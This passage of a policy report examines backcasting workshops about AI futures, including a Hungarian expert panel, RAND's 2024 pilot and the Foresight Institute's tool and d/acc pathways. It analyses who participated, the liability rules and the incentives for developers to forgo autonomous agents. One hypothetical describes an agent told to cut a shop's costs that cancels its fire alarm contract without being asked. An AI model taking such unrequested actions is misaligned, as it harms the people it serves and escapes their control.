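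Less profit-seeking is an instrument on the map, not a precondition, but it has much the same gap. Most participants agreed that profit had to become less dominant. The researchers describe the variables and how they connect, but they don't list dated steps with someone responsible for each. They write that regulation would help bring this future about and mention the European Union's AI Act as a start. The Act sets rules according to how risky a use of AI is, though, so a company can comply with all of them and still try to make as much money as possible.

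The arrow counts also depend on how finely the researchers divided the variables. They treated social justice, social well-being and social resilience as separate variables. Had they combined these into "a good society", well-being might have had eight arrows instead of ten, and the combined variable might have had more than any other. A missing arrow may mean that two things are unrelated, or only that the sixteen people involved ran out of time before anyone mentioned the connection.

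The researchers influenced the content in other ways too. They called the workshop "Artificial Intelligence serving the future" so that it would cover the environment as well as humanity, and one of the sixteen participants was a professor of ecological economics. The study is therefore rather weak evidence that AI specialists, left to themselves, would put nature at the centre of their plans. The participants never used the phrase "entangled AI", although it is now the best-known part of their vision.

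### What the panel exposed and missed

In their closing reflections, participants noticed that they had hardly discussed technology itself and had talked instead about the economy, ethics and how people should live together. This is probably the exercise's most useful finding, because people who build AI for a living had concluded that most of what they wanted from AI depended on things other than the technology.

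The vision also contains several conflicts that the panel did not resolve. The table also lists some people who could settle them, though these suggestions are not the panel's.

| Part of the vision | Conflict | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised ownership | Small communities may not be able to afford the computing that advanced AI needs | Governments that fund computing, competition authorities |
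| Open knowledge about AI | Anyone can alter an open model, which makes oversight harder | Legislators, AI developers |
| Oversight by experts | A liquid democracy might vote to overrule them | Whoever appoints the experts |
| Freedom to opt out | AI is supposed to curb overconsumption, which someone who opts out could continue | Parliaments, through taxes or rationing |
| A fair share of AI's income for everyone | Sharing between rich and poor communities seems to need a central authority | National tax authorities |

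The researchers acknowledge gaps in the discussion. Participants mentioned bias and inequality but did not consider them in detail, and they said little about virtual environments or using technology to enhance the human body. Nobody brought up EU regulation, although all the participants were European.

That last omission is serious for a backcast. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and governments and the European Parliament were still working on the text when the panel met. It became law in 2024. Identifiable people, including Hungarian ministers, were therefore already making the largest decision before the panel's 2025 milestone. The panel's members came from business, universities, civil society and the media, and none came from government, where someone might have raised the Act.

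All the participants were white, and all but one were men. The researchers say they tried to recruit a more varied group, and that the panel's makeup reflects who develops AI in Hungary. This reasonably explains the makeup but does less to justify the panel's authority. If the researchers had drawn sixteen people at random from a population that was half women, the chance of getting at most one woman would have been about 1 in 3,900.

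It is hard to know how a different panel would have changed the vision. These men did think of rewarding unpaid work, which women do more of in most countries. But they could not say from experience what it is like when a hospital's software works less well for people like them. They mentioned bias without pursuing it, as one might expect from people who have rarely suffered from it.

Corvinus University of Budapest's *There is a chance to a perfect future* (2024) presents the findings two years later as guidance for regulating AI responsibly and treating it as a commons, or shared resource. It reports no law, budget or product resulting from the study. The researchers recommend repeating such exercises regularly and using the results in policy, but nobody seems to have been responsible for this. The Dutch food studies had shown how much follow-up depends on someone taking it on.

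### Letting the end state emerge

In John Robinson's Canadian energy study, the analysts decided what counted as success. By 2003 he had changed his view and was arguing that the desired future should emerge from discussion with the people who would use the results, instead of being fixed by analysts at the start.

He starts from the premise that choosing a future involves values, over which analysts have no special authority. People also don't arrive with a complete set of preferences about 2060. They may want cheap AI services, local control and low energy use, and find out which they care about most only when they see that they can't have all three. If the analysts have already fixed the end state, participants can't change it to reflect what they learn. Wilson and colleagues therefore describe many backcasts as exercises in social learning, in which finding out what people value matters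 as much as planning how to get it.

However, a desired future can emerge only from the people who take part. Wilson and colleagues note that researchers typically set the scope, timescale and geographical area before anyone else joins. In the part of the Vancouver-area project they describe, local and regional policymakers developed strategies for 2040 without the region's other residents.

Organisers can also make the final choice themselves. CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, ran a backcast about European AI in 2045 with 21 experts. The experts combined pictures of global politics and research with pictures of the workplace (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025, *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence*). The organisers then picked two of the resulting futures (Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller, 2026, *Through the silicon crystal ball*). In one, countries coordinate, markets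 lead and automation grows exponentially. In the other, the world is fragmented, governments lead, and innovation is slower and centred on people.

The participants worked back from 2045 within these two futures to find the policies that would give Europe an excellent AI sector. That sector was the real end state, and the project had chosen it before the experts met. They could discuss how to build it in a fragmented world, but not whether Europe should spend the money on hospitals instead.

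### The case for experts

Experts know things about the future that other people don't, especially what can't happen. If a group wants every village to train its own advanced AI model, an engineer can point out what the computers and electricity would cost. Experts are also easier to bring together, and they can discuss a technical subject without having to define the basic terms first.

These are good reasons to have AI experts check a pathway, but weaker reasons to let them choose the end state, as the Hungarian panel shows. Its members knew a great deal about software, but their vision was mostly about democracy, ownership and the purpose of work. A car company's AI developer has the same right to an opinion on profit as a bus driver or anyone else.

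The same research project separately studied what young Hungarian adults expect from AI, according to Horvath, whose doctoral dissertation at Corvinus is part of it. Only the AI specialists took part in the backcast. It would have been interesting to swap the two groups' tasks, because people who were young adults in 2022 will spend much more of their lives in the world of 2060 than an established professor will.

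Researchers often intend to include more people than they manage to. Musch and von Streit (2020), in *(Un)intended effects of participation in sustainability science*, compared the plans of 31 participatory studies with what the researchers did. They looked for signs of four approaches to participation. In a functional process, experts help solve a problem. In a competitive process, participants vote or bargain over options. A deliberative process brings in everyone affected and seeks a fair consensus. An emancipatory process tries to give power and knowledge to people usually excluded from politics.

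In 18 of the 31 studies, researchers aimed to include all affected perspectives, but in 19 they involved only people they considered to have relevant expertise. At least six studies therefore had the broader aim but included only these experts. In 22 studies, participants chose between ready-made options, bargained or voted. Only six studies used a single approach throughout.

Musch and von Streit attribute this mainly to rigid methods, a lack of time, and difficulty reaching people outside existing networks. In one English study, researchers hoped to work with a rural community on managing its land and coast. The locals were unenthusiastic, so the team held one workshop with national officials and wrote the indicators of sustainability itself. Musch and von Streit also include their own project in southern Germany, which involved more than 100 people. They had planned for open discussion,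 but time ran short and participants had to settle on a common position by voting.

The comparison is limited because Musch and von Streit chose studies largely because the process was described in enough detail, and 24 of the 31 were European. They also judged most of the studies from published articles, which may leave things out. But researchers with the most to hide probably don't publish full accounts, so the gap between plans and practice could well be wider in other studies.

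Inviting more people to take part doesn't settle who makes the final decision. In a Swedish study from 2009, local politicians discussed climate scenarios that researchers had prepared, and selected citizens then evaluated the scenarios. The experts who calculated the energy savings could not accept the citizens' results because those results would not have met the project's climate target.

The experts' arithmetic may have been right. If so, the project's mistake was to ask citizens for a judgement it would accept only if it met the target. The researchers could have told citizens at the start that the target was fixed and asked how they would prefer to reach it, or left the target open and shown them what a weaker one would mean. Either would have been more honest, though some citizens might not have taken part if told that the main decision had already been made.

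Musch and von Streit distinguish three reasons for participation. It may produce better solutions, make people more likely to accept them, or give people a say because they are entitled to one. The sixteen specialists on the Hungarian panel can do quite well on the first. But they do little to win acceptance among the millions of Hungarians who have never heard of the panel, and nothing to fulfil anyone's right to be consulted.

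### When people agree on a word

A small group's preferences can end up presented as everyone's desired future without anyone intending it. The panel agrees on a vision, the researchers summarise it, and the university tells the public how "humanity" could put technology at the service of well-being. Later readers learn that the panel agreed, but not how few people that was or how much their agreement depended on a word that each of them understood differently.

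"Open" is such a word. The Hungarian vision calls for knowledge about AI to become open source and available to anyone. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, report on a workshop that brought together people from several sectors to imagine desirable futures and plan how to reach them. Participants shared high-level aspirations, but when they turned these into actions they disagreed about four things:

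- whether openness is a goal in itself or a means to something else
- whether to make more things open, or to make sure that people can really use what is open already
- whether openness should be compulsory or depend on the circumstances
- whether openness is enough, or only works with good governance and responsible use

Suppose a rural clinic wants an AI model that reads X-rays. A developer puts an open one online for free, but the clinic has no suitable computer and nobody who can install it. A law could also require the developer to publish the model's training data, which would help researchers look for errors but might expose patients' records. Supporters and opponents of such a law could both have endorsed the Hungarian vision.

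They could also disagree about whether the developer had complied. The Open Source Initiative, a standards body, defines open-source AI as requiring detailed information about the training data but not all of the data itself. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model and published its training methods, but not its training data. Smith and colleagues point out that whoever decides what counts as open gains power over regulation and research. This applies to them too, since the paper's 23 authors include people from the Open Source Initiative and Mozilla, which both have a stake in how openness is defined.

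The workshop run by Smith and colleagues revealed more about openness than the Hungarian one did, partly because its subject was narrower and partly because of what the researchers chose to report. Smith and colleagues treat the disagreements as a main result, whereas Köves and her colleagues report that "most participants" agreed about profit. That could mean anywhere from nine to fifteen of the sixteen people, and the minority's reasons might have been the best available guide to how companies would respond.

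### Citizens, future people and dissenters

Citizen deliberation is one way to include people who aren't specialists. In recent dialogues held around the world, researchers gave citizens scenarios about how people might use AI, including generative AI, and asked what they needed and what governance should focus on. Participants could say what they wanted the rules to protect without knowing how a model works. But they were responding to somebody else's scenarios, so they had more influence over the safeguards than over which future to aim for.

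Choosing participants by lot would prevent a panel as lopsided as the Hungarian one, but a small group can still miss minorities. Suppose 5% of the population hold a particular view, perhaps because they have a disability that most AI products ignore. The chance that a random group of sixteen includes none of them is

0.95<sup>16</sup> = 0.44,

or 44%. With 60 people, the chance falls to about 5%. Even then the group would be likely to contain only about three people with this view, who might keep quiet or lose every vote. Organisers who want to hear from a small minority have to invite its members deliberately.

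A panel cannot include people who have not been born yet. A child born in 2030 will be 30 in 2060, when a panel member who was 45 in 2022 will be 83. An advocate such as the Welsh Future Generations Commissioner can speak for future people but has to guess what they will want. The panel could have reduced this guesswork by favouring arrangements that later generations can undo. The right to opt out of AI is a good start if hospitals and schools keep working for people who opt out. Limits on consumption that AI enforces automatically might be much harder to reverse. The panel could also have written a review into the plan, so that a new group, including people who were children in 2022, would rewrite the end state in 2040 before anyone took that decade's steps. Agreeing on only a few conditions, as The Natural Step does, would also leave more for later generations to decide.

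Dissenters are easier to include, because they are often already taking part. Workshops tend to leave out their views because organisers want a single vision at the end. Musch and von Streit warn, citing earlier research, that insisting on consensus can hide deep differences and reinforce existing power. Hermann (2026), who guided a group writing a utopian AI scenario at a workshop in Germany, had a related worry that the idea of a "perfect society" can easily turn authoritarian. The organisers had assigned other groups a dystopian and an ambivalent scenario, so participants at least heard about other futures.

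A Policy Delphi deals with disagreement more directly. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between, so they can reconsider without having to argue with a senior colleague. The policy version looks for the main disagreements as well as consensus. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used two rounds to examine where European policymakers, researchers and NGOs disagreed about the future of AI governance. A Policy Delphi could have shown how many of the sixteen people on the Hungarian panel had doubts about profit and what those doubts were, though it would not have made the panel more representative.

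The panel could then have written two backcasts, one for a 2060 in which profit matters much less and another in which companies still compete for it under strict rules. Some steps would probably appear in both, such as giving independent researchers access to AI systems, and a government could take those without settling the argument about capitalism. Other steps, such as changes to company ownership, might appear in only one. A government would most need to hear from people outside the panel about steps like these, because taking them means choosing between the two futures.

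## RAND's 2024 workshop: two AI futures and the use of history

Two years after the Hungarian panel met, RAND, an American research organisation, asked workshop participants to work back from two AI futures instead of one, neither of which they had chosen. RAND ran the one-day workshop in Washington on 12 June 2024 with the Long Run Institute, whose staff supplied some history. Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025) describe the workshop in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*.

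The organisers wanted to find out whether history could improve backcasting. AI may change society so much that people have trouble picturing the result. History can help them, because the past was often very different from the present. People can also check an imagined transition for wishful thinking by comparing it with real ones.

Twelve people took part, including business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress. Most already had some connection with one of the organisers.

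### Two worlds in 2045

"Rising Choir" came second in a Foresight Institute competition for hopeful pictures of 2045, according to the institute's own podcast, *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*. Robert Lempert of RAND had taught the contestants how to build such worlds.

In Rising Choir, there are on average two humanoid robots per person, robots do more than 95% of daily tasks, and the world economy has grown twentyfold. An open-source AI tool called V.O.I.C.E. gathers the opinions of billions of people and proposes compromises on anything from a new drinking fountain to an international treaty. Everyone has a right to a basic income and a basic amount of computing. Regulation and technical limits have kept AI from becoming AGI.

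RAND's staff wrote "The Singularis" as a less decentralised alternative. In this world, ordinary humans live happily alongside people with AI enhancements. AI systems allocate resources, people work ten hours a week, and enhanced athletes compete in "Hyperhuman" leagues. The staff used Claude to edit this scenario and ChatGPT to help edit Rising Choir. This may explain phrases such as "unity amidst boundless diversity", which are hard to work back from.

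Participants split into two groups, one for each future. Each group imagined that it had written a bestseller in 2045 about how AI had, to most people's surprise, led to a flourishing world. The organisers asked what key actions people had taken between 2025 and 2030, what happened next, and which surprises had helped or hindered. After an hour, a well-known AI journalist interviewed someone from each group as the book's author. Other backcasting workshops could copy the interview, because a reporter can ask for details that a group working with sticky notes may never settle, such as who passed a law and when.

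### The morning

The Rising Choir group spent much of its hour questioning the scenario. Participants compared V.O.I.C.E. with TikTok, which also shapes public opinion but is run by a single company, whereas V.O.I.C.E. is supposed to grow out of radical decentralisation. They doubted that such a tool would give enough weight to expert knowledge. Countries also have different rules on data and free speech, which would make it hard for one platform to serve them all.

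The group also questioned the twentyfold growth, and arithmetic supports its doubts. The world economy would have to grow by about 16% a year for twenty years, doubling every four to five years. The highest estimate in the participants' reading of how much AI might add to annual productivity growth was McKinsey's, at 3.4 percentage points in advanced economies. If AI added that much everywhere for twenty years, on top of ordinary growth of 3% a year, the world economy would be only about three and a half times as large.

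The robots raise a similar problem. If "two per person" covers the whole world, people would need about 19 billion robots by 2045, or nearly a billion a year from 2025. That is about ten times the world's annual production of motor vehicles. Working back from this figure could have given the group a year by which the first very large robot factories must be running, similar to the town's boiler deadline. The group discussed whether robots could make up for shrinking populations, but without such a calculation. One figure it used, a Chinese population of perhaps 700 million by 2060, is far below the UN's central projection of more than a billion.

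The Singularis group also objected that some people enjoy their work or want the status it brings, so they might not welcome a ten-hour week. But this group did find a pathway, in which patients with chronic diseases or disabilities ask for AI enhancements as treatment and regulators approve them. The treatments then go beyond restoring health and give people abilities no human has had before.

This pathway is plausible partly because it doesn't require anyone to want a posthuman society. The patients want to get better, and the regulators consider one product at a time.

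It also exposed a conflict over who may be enhanced and who decides, which the scenario's talk of harmony had hidden. Participants looked to sport for an existing rule, under which athletes may control their diets as strictly as they like but may not take growth hormone. Medical need would be a weak limit on enhancement because, as participants noted, 60% of Americans have a chronic condition. They also worried about enhancements that would make people better criminals.

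Suppose a company develops an implant that restores memory in people with dementia and gives healthy people exceptional memory. A regulator approves it for dementia. American doctors can generally prescribe approved products for other purposes, so this approval may let healthy people use the implant for enhancement long before any parliament debates it. The group came close to identifying a decision point here, but it named no agency and gave no date.

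### Weavers, power stations and monopolies

Over lunch, staff from the Long Run Institute presented three case studies from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

"Brave New Worlds" dealt with technology and workers. In Britain, power looms displaced several hundred thousand skilled weavers, and the real wages of handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820. On one account, workers' wages took about 70 years to catch up with productivity, though more recent research suggests they rose sooner.

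"Boom and Bust" covered electricity and investment. Thomas Edison began distributing electric power in 1882, but it had no large effect on the economy for about forty years, until owners redesigned their factories around it. Investors also created bubbles in railways, bicycles and internet companies, and the crashes that followed could discourage further investment.

"Monopoly's Moment and Markets of the Mind" described how governments dealt with powerful companies in oil, electricity and telephones. Some private utilities asked for regulation because they feared the alternative was public ownership.

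The groups could have used dates from these histories to test their pathways. The United States passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, and the courts broke up Standard Oil in 1911. That took 21 years, the same as from the workshop to 2045. Anyone whose pathway includes breaking up an AI monopoly therefore has a reason to start with existing laws.

If AI follows electricity's forty-year delay, counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, its main economic effects would arrive in about 2062, well after the target year. But this estimate depends heavily on the starting point. The case study mentions that the first AI programs date from the 1950s, so much of the delay may already be over.

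### The afternoon

After lunch the groups met for another hour to rework their pathways, and both moved away from their scenarios.

The Rising Choir group discussed how to rebuild twentieth-century institutions. Participants cited Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources without state direction. They imagined worldwide networks with rules unlike those of national governments, and gave cryptocurrency as an early example. They also wanted new ways to measure well-being.

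This group suggested one possible route to a decentralised society, in which a political or economic shock causes a backlash, new values become prominent, and people use technology to organise themselves differently. This is closer to a pathway than anything the group came up with in the morning, but it depends on a helpful shock, which planners cannot choose to have. Participants recognised that such changes could end badly. They also argued that AI would be less transformational than some people expect, which is hard to reconcile with a future in which robots do nearly everything.

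The Singularis group discussed regulation and investment. Its members recalled that after many scientists signed open letters about the dangers of AI, large companies proposed licensing rules that could be read as an attempt to keep out competitors. They wanted more flexible regulation but thought governments lacked the expertise for it. Universities cannot afford to reproduce the results of commercial laboratories, and many of their best researchers leave for industry. Governments therefore get much of their technical advice from people who work for the companies they might regulate.

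That was probably the most useful finding of the afternoon, but Lempert and colleagues do not record anyone returning to the question of who may be enhanced. In the closing session, participants discussed monopolies, dependence on a few cloud providers, cooperation between countries, and whether AI services might one day count as essential utilities.

### Steps without dates

The table lists the workshop's main results. Participants mostly spoke in general terms of "government" and "regulators", so some of the actors in the last column are only the most likely candidates.

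| What came up | Kind | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Give government its own AI expertise | Missing step | Legislatures, through budgets |
| Adapt antitrust law to markets that concentrate quickly | Missing step | Legislatures and competition authorities |
| Decide who may be enhanced, and how far | Conflict | Medical regulators and insurers |
| License AI developers without protecting incumbents | Conflict | Legislatures |
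| Approve treatments that also enhance people | Decision point | Medical regulators |
| Class AI services as utilities | Decision point | Legislatures and utility regulators |

None of these has a date, although the organisers had asked about 2025 to 2030. The Foresight Institute later published two AI futures with dated steps.

The group also does not seem to have discussed how regulation came about in Rising Choir. If regulation helped to keep AI from becoming AGI, somebody must have written the rules, persuaded rival countries to accept them, and enforced them for years, which may be the most important step on the pathway. Manufacturers in Rising Choir also cannot update the robots remotely because of "past security concerns", so something presumably went wrong before 2045 that a backcaster would want to identify.

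The organisers made such questions harder to ask by excluding existential risks from AGI. They did this because they wanted to know how AI could lead to a good future, and a group can easily spend a whole day on disasters. But any pathway to 2045 has to avoid those dangers, even if nobody mentions them. Excluding them also removed the most obvious reason why anyone would have limited AGI.

Lempert and colleagues also do not report which near-term steps the two pathways had in common, although participants were told beforehand that they would note these. Government expertise would probably have been among them, because officials would need it to check V.O.I.C.E. for fake voters in one world and to assess brain implants in the other.

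### Did history make the difference?

Lempert and colleagues think the case studies helped move the discussion from criticising the scenarios towards a broader view. They may be right, but every participant heard the history, so there was no comparison group. A second hour of discussion might have gone better even without the case studies. By the afternoon, participants had already voiced their objections, heard from the other group and watched the interviews, and the first hour had given them very little time to explain 21 years of change in technology, values and the economy.

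The written account is also a summary, not a transcript. Its summary of the afternoon discussion cites DeepSeek as evidence that useful AI may cost less to build than people thought. DeepSeek became widely known for this in January 2025, seven months after the workshop, so the example was probably added later.

The historical case studies may have steered the groups as well as broadened their view. They covered workers, investment and monopolies, and the afternoon discussions covered much the same subjects. The Singularis group had found a medical pathway in the morning, but none of the case studies covered medicine. One on growth hormone or early organ transplants might have kept the group discussing who may be enhanced.

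Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, another RAND study, that different kinds of AI call for different historical comparisons. AI that is dangerous, expensive and easy to monitor may suit international governance like that for nuclear technology. AI with minimal risks may suit governance like the internet's, while genetic engineering may be a better guide to AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain. The organisers' choice of case studies therefore influences the lessons, much as their choice of end state influences a backcast.

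Lempert and colleagues suggest that participants in future workshops could write their own scenarios, which might take two days instead of one. They also recommend scenarios with more detail and data behind them, and a wider range of participants. Organisers should also test the effect of history, they say, by surveying participants before and after, analysing what participants say, and running some groups without the history.

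Such a test would need several groups of each kind, because people in the same group influence one another and so each group counts as only one result. Suppose two groups hear history, two do not, and judges rank all four by how broad their discussions were. If history makes no difference, the two history groups will take the top two places by luck one time in six. With four groups of each kind, the chance that the history groups take the top four places falls to one in seventy.

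The organisers supplied both futures because the participants had not embraced any existing one and had no time to create their own. When a group argues with somebody else's end state, it can be hard to tell whether people think it is impossible or just don't want it. Letting participants write the scenarios would fix this problem.

But a future that participants want may be no easier to reach. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, looked back on a 2025 workshop about life after AGI and said that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected after AGI. RAND's twelve participants also found the task difficult.

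### Road to Zero

RAND had used backcasting under much easier conditions six years earlier. For *The Road to Zero*, Ecola, Popper and colleagues (2018) held workshops with members of a coalition that already wanted to end all traffic deaths in the United States by 2050. The trade publication Traffic Technology Today reported that the coalition had 629 member organisations, including government bodies.

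The coalition's end state, unlike "human flourishing", was a number that anyone could check. More than 100 people were dying on American roads every day. If deaths fell in a straight line from 2018 to zero in 2050, there would be about 50 a day in 2034, so the coalition could tell whether it was on course.

People also knew much more about how to reach the goal. Ecola and colleagues recommend doing more of what already works, such as reducing speeds where crashes are likely, redesigning roads and improving trauma care. They also recommend adopting technology faster, from automatic braking to vehicles that largely drive themselves. They want Americans to give safety a higher priority and to design the transport system so that drivers' inevitable mistakes don't kill anyone. The study lists actions for each group involved, including vehicle manufacturers, road engineers, emergency services and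 the courts.

A shared goal did not remove every conflict. Slower roads annoy drivers, and manufacturers may resist new rules. In the study's picture of 2050, such rules face less opposition because road deaths have become rarer and Americans are less willing to accept them. That could happen, but the opposition might keep deaths from becoming rarer.

The coalition had an organisation to carry the work forward, the non-profit National Safety Council, which manages it and later asked supporters to urge the Biden administration to commit to zero deaths by 2050. American road deaths were nevertheless higher in 2021 than in 2018, though they have fallen since. In a similar Australian case, governments had set the goal before the backcast began. Austroads' *FAQs and Fact Sheets* describes a method for working back from a road system free of serious injury in 2050, a target already in the strategies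 of the authorities that would use the method.

The participants in the AI workshop might also have found a narrower goal they shared. Many wanted government to have advisers who understand AI and don't work for AI companies, so they could have started from a public body able to test the most capable AI models by 2030. This goal would have been less inspiring than either utopia, but they could have worked out how many people to hire, what to pay them and which committee would have to approve the money.

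### After the pilot

Lempert and colleagues hoped policymakers would use the method more widely. A RAND research centre paid for the pilot from a private gift, so no government department had commissioned it or had to respond to it. No law or budget appears to have resulted.

No one appears to have repeated the pilot by October 2026. In April 2025 *New Report*, a notice from SIERC, an institute led by one of the authors, called the publication the culmination of a two-year collaboration and mentioned no second workshop. RAND has continued to study AI governance in other ways. Its *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* draws on five tabletop exercises, interviews and published research to suggest what businesses and civil society can do. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes another workshop in which participants worked with two futures, and the organisers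 plan to publish more detailed versions this autumn. Neither project repeats the pilot, so the evidence that history improves a backcast still comes from one afternoon workshop with twelve participants.

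## The Foresight Institute's AI Pathways: two futures with dated steps

RAND's participants proposed several things governments could do about AI, but put no dates on them. In 2025 the Foresight Institute, whose competition produced the Rising Choir scenario, set out two scenarios in *AI Pathways*, each with its own timeline. In one, people rely on powerful AI tools that they control and that have little ability to act on their own. In the other, called d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), many separate groups build and run their own technology, and prioritise technology that protects people.

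The target year is 2035. The Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* offers the scenarios as starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements".

### Interviews, feedback and the direction of reasoning

Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios. They interviewed researchers, technologists and institutional decision-makers, then revised their drafts after several rounds of feedback. They name 13 contributors to each scenario and say that none of them necessarily endorses the result. Three of the 13 contributors to the tool scenario work at Anthropic, Google or DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), companies that would have to hold back from building agents in that scenario. The d/acc contributors include Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who proposed d/acc in 2023. No contributor to either scenario is listed as affiliated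 with a legislature or regulator.

Petrini and Erkers reasoned both forward from the present and back from the future, but AI Pathways is closer to a pair of what-if scenarios than to a strict backcast. The Foresight Institute introduced the project by asking what it would take to reach each future, which is a backcasting question. The scenarios, however, describe the consequences of choosing to scale up tools instead of agents. Petrini and Erkers say they made each scenario plausible "given specific conditions", and their account of the work has no separate stage of reasoning back from 2035.

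This matters because a what-if scenario can begin by supposing that developers choose tools. A backcast has to explain why they would.

AI Pathways covers these two futures because people often mention them but rarely describe them in detail. It leaves readers to decide which one they would most want to help bring about.

### The tool pathway

The tool pathway ends in a world where advanced AI systems, often narrow ones, support human judgement and provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. For example, a hospital's AI tool might read a scan and list possible diagnoses for a doctor to consider. An agent built on the same model might also order further tests, change the prescription and write to the patient.

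Besides safety measures, the scenario proposes capital dividend funds, in which national or regional bodies own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories and pay the dividends to citizens. The funds would give people an income if AI reduces their wages.

A backward calculation shows what such a fund would require. Suppose a country with 10 million adults wants to pay each of them $1,000 a year from 2035. The payments would total $10 billion a year, so a fund that earns 4% would need $250 billion. To reach that, the finance ministry would have to put in about $21 billion a year from 2026 to 2035 and reinvest all the returns. That is about twice what citizens would later receive each year, and the ministry would have to start almost at once. A government could instead take shares directly from AI companies, but they would resist.

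The main tension in this pathway is between safety and speed, one of the trade-offs Erkers discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). A tool that waits for a person to approve each step will usually be slower than an agent that continues without approval. Poverty would also remain a problem in this scenario.

### The d/acc pathway

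The d/acc pathway ends in a world where people coordinate from the bottom up, keep their data private, and rely on systems that can survive failures. Its actors are mostly communities, scientists and small energy producers. Scientists divide their careers between universities, open-source projects, commercial work and prediction markets, so no single institution controls their prospects.

In the scenario, energy is the clearest example of how such a world would pay for itself. Neighbourhoods install solar panels and batteries in microgrids, local networks that can disconnect from the main grid during a power cut. The rest of the time they stay connected and make money by storing cheap electricity and selling it when prices rise. This depends on falling costs and new sources of income making local systems profitable. The most successful projects provide services to the grid instead of trying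 to leave it.

A reader called Denkenberger objected in a comment on the Foresight Institute's launch post that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days' electricity. If each of the town's 10,000 homes uses 30 kilowatt-hours a day and storage costs $200 per kilowatt-hour, four hours of backup costs $10 million and three days costs $180 million. The four-hour battery can earn money every day, but most of the three-day battery's capacity would go unused for years until an emergency. Investors will therefore pay for the four-hour battery but probably not the three-day one.

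In the scenario, rich communities can afford backup for several days, while poorer ones remain vulnerable. Subsidies could narrow the gap, but raising the taxes to fund them would require a fairly strong central authority, even in a decentralised pathway.

Denkenberger also doubted the scenario's local container farms, because growing food under artificial light uses a lot of energy. He thought most scientists would rather specialise, and was more positive about using electric cars to support the grid. These criticisms mostly concern cost, which makes them easier to settle than disagreements about what a good society is. Replacing the container farms would not have to change the end state.

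### How developers might give up agents

In the tool pathway, developers have to forgo autonomous agents that customers would pay for. A backcaster could divide this into the links below. The divisions and reasons are illustrative, since Petrini and Erkers did not present the pathway this way.

| Link | Who must act | Why they would | If a competitor does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define an agent | Regulators and standards bodies | Courts and buyers need a clear rule | It relabels its agents as tools |
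| Stop selling unattended agents | AI developers | Fear of damages or loss of insurance | It takes their customers |
| Stop using them internally | AI developers | Fear of accidents | Its research moves faster |
| Choose tools | Companies that buy AI | They want staff to stay in control | Rival buyers may cut their costs |
| Apply the rule abroad | Governments | They fear the same accidents | Developers move, or customers buy from abroad |

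The definition is hard to get right. A self-driving car makes thousands of decisions without human approval, but it goes only where its passenger tells it to. Programmers may let a coding system edit forty files before it reports back. If the rule requires human approval, a company could comply by having a busy employee press a button every hour without reading anything. A rule that limits which outside systems an AI can change would be harder to evade. AI systems have also gradually become more autonomous, so there is no obvious point at which a developer should stop.

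Commercial pressure is strongest at the second link. Suppose two companies dominate the market and would earn these annual profits:

| | Rival sells only tools | Rival sells agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Company sells only tools** | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| **Company sells agents** | $16 billion | $9 billion |

Each company earns more by selling agents, whatever its rival does. If both sell them, each earns $9 billion, instead of the $10 billion each would earn if both held back. A public promise by one company to hold back doesn't help much, because it makes selling agents more profitable for the other.

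Liability could change this. If a developer expects to pay more than $6 billion a year in damages caused by its agents, selling only tools becomes the better choice in both columns. A one-in-ten chance each year of a $60 billion accident would bring expected damages to that threshold, provided the developer pays for all of it. If courts make customers pay half, the accident would have to cost $120 billion.

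Current law makes this hard to predict. Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI* that courts struggle to assign responsibility for agents because the user may not have fully chosen the harmful action and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. For example, an agent asked to reduce a shop's costs might cancel its fire alarm contract, which the shop never requested and the developer, who had never heard of the shop, may not have foreseen. Harm from a pure tool is simpler because ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings apply. Developers who want to know their legal risks therefore have some reason to prefer tools, but those who expect to escape blame have a reason to prefer agents.

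Liability also has less effect on companies with little to lose. A start-up with $1 billion in assets that owed $60 billion would go bankrupt, and its victims would bear most of the cost. Compulsory insurance could fix this, because an insurer would charge for the risk before an accident happened. But Afroze reports in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* that leading insurers such as AIG and W.R. Berkley are moving to exclude AI-related liabilities from standard business policies, and that specialised cover is still scarce. These exclusions would push companies towards tools only if insurers kept covering tools, and an exclusion for everything related to AI would apply to a diagnostic tool as much as to an unattended agent.

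The law also takes time. If a legislature needs two years to pass a liability rule, and the courts need another five to settle the first large case, work on the rule has to begin by 2028 for developers to know what they are liable for by 2035. The final link may take longer, because a government that restricts its own companies will want evidence that other governments are doing the same.

Anthony Aguirre contributed to the tool scenario and runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. He has argued for several of these measures. The Existential Hope Podcast's *Tools or Agents?* (2025) lists incentives, liability and design choices as ways to steer AI towards tools. By May 2026 he was also calling for limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation, in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not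 AI Replacements*. The additions make sense because a company can choose a safer design by itself but needs governments to stop its rivals from undercutting it.

### Agents in 2026

Developers have not held back so far. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 newsletter article from Astral Codex Ten, credits another scenario, *AI 2027*, with predicting the rise and "quick takeover" of coding agents early that year. Customers are also moving away from the tool pathway. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. They could return to tools later, but each year they will have more work organised around agents.

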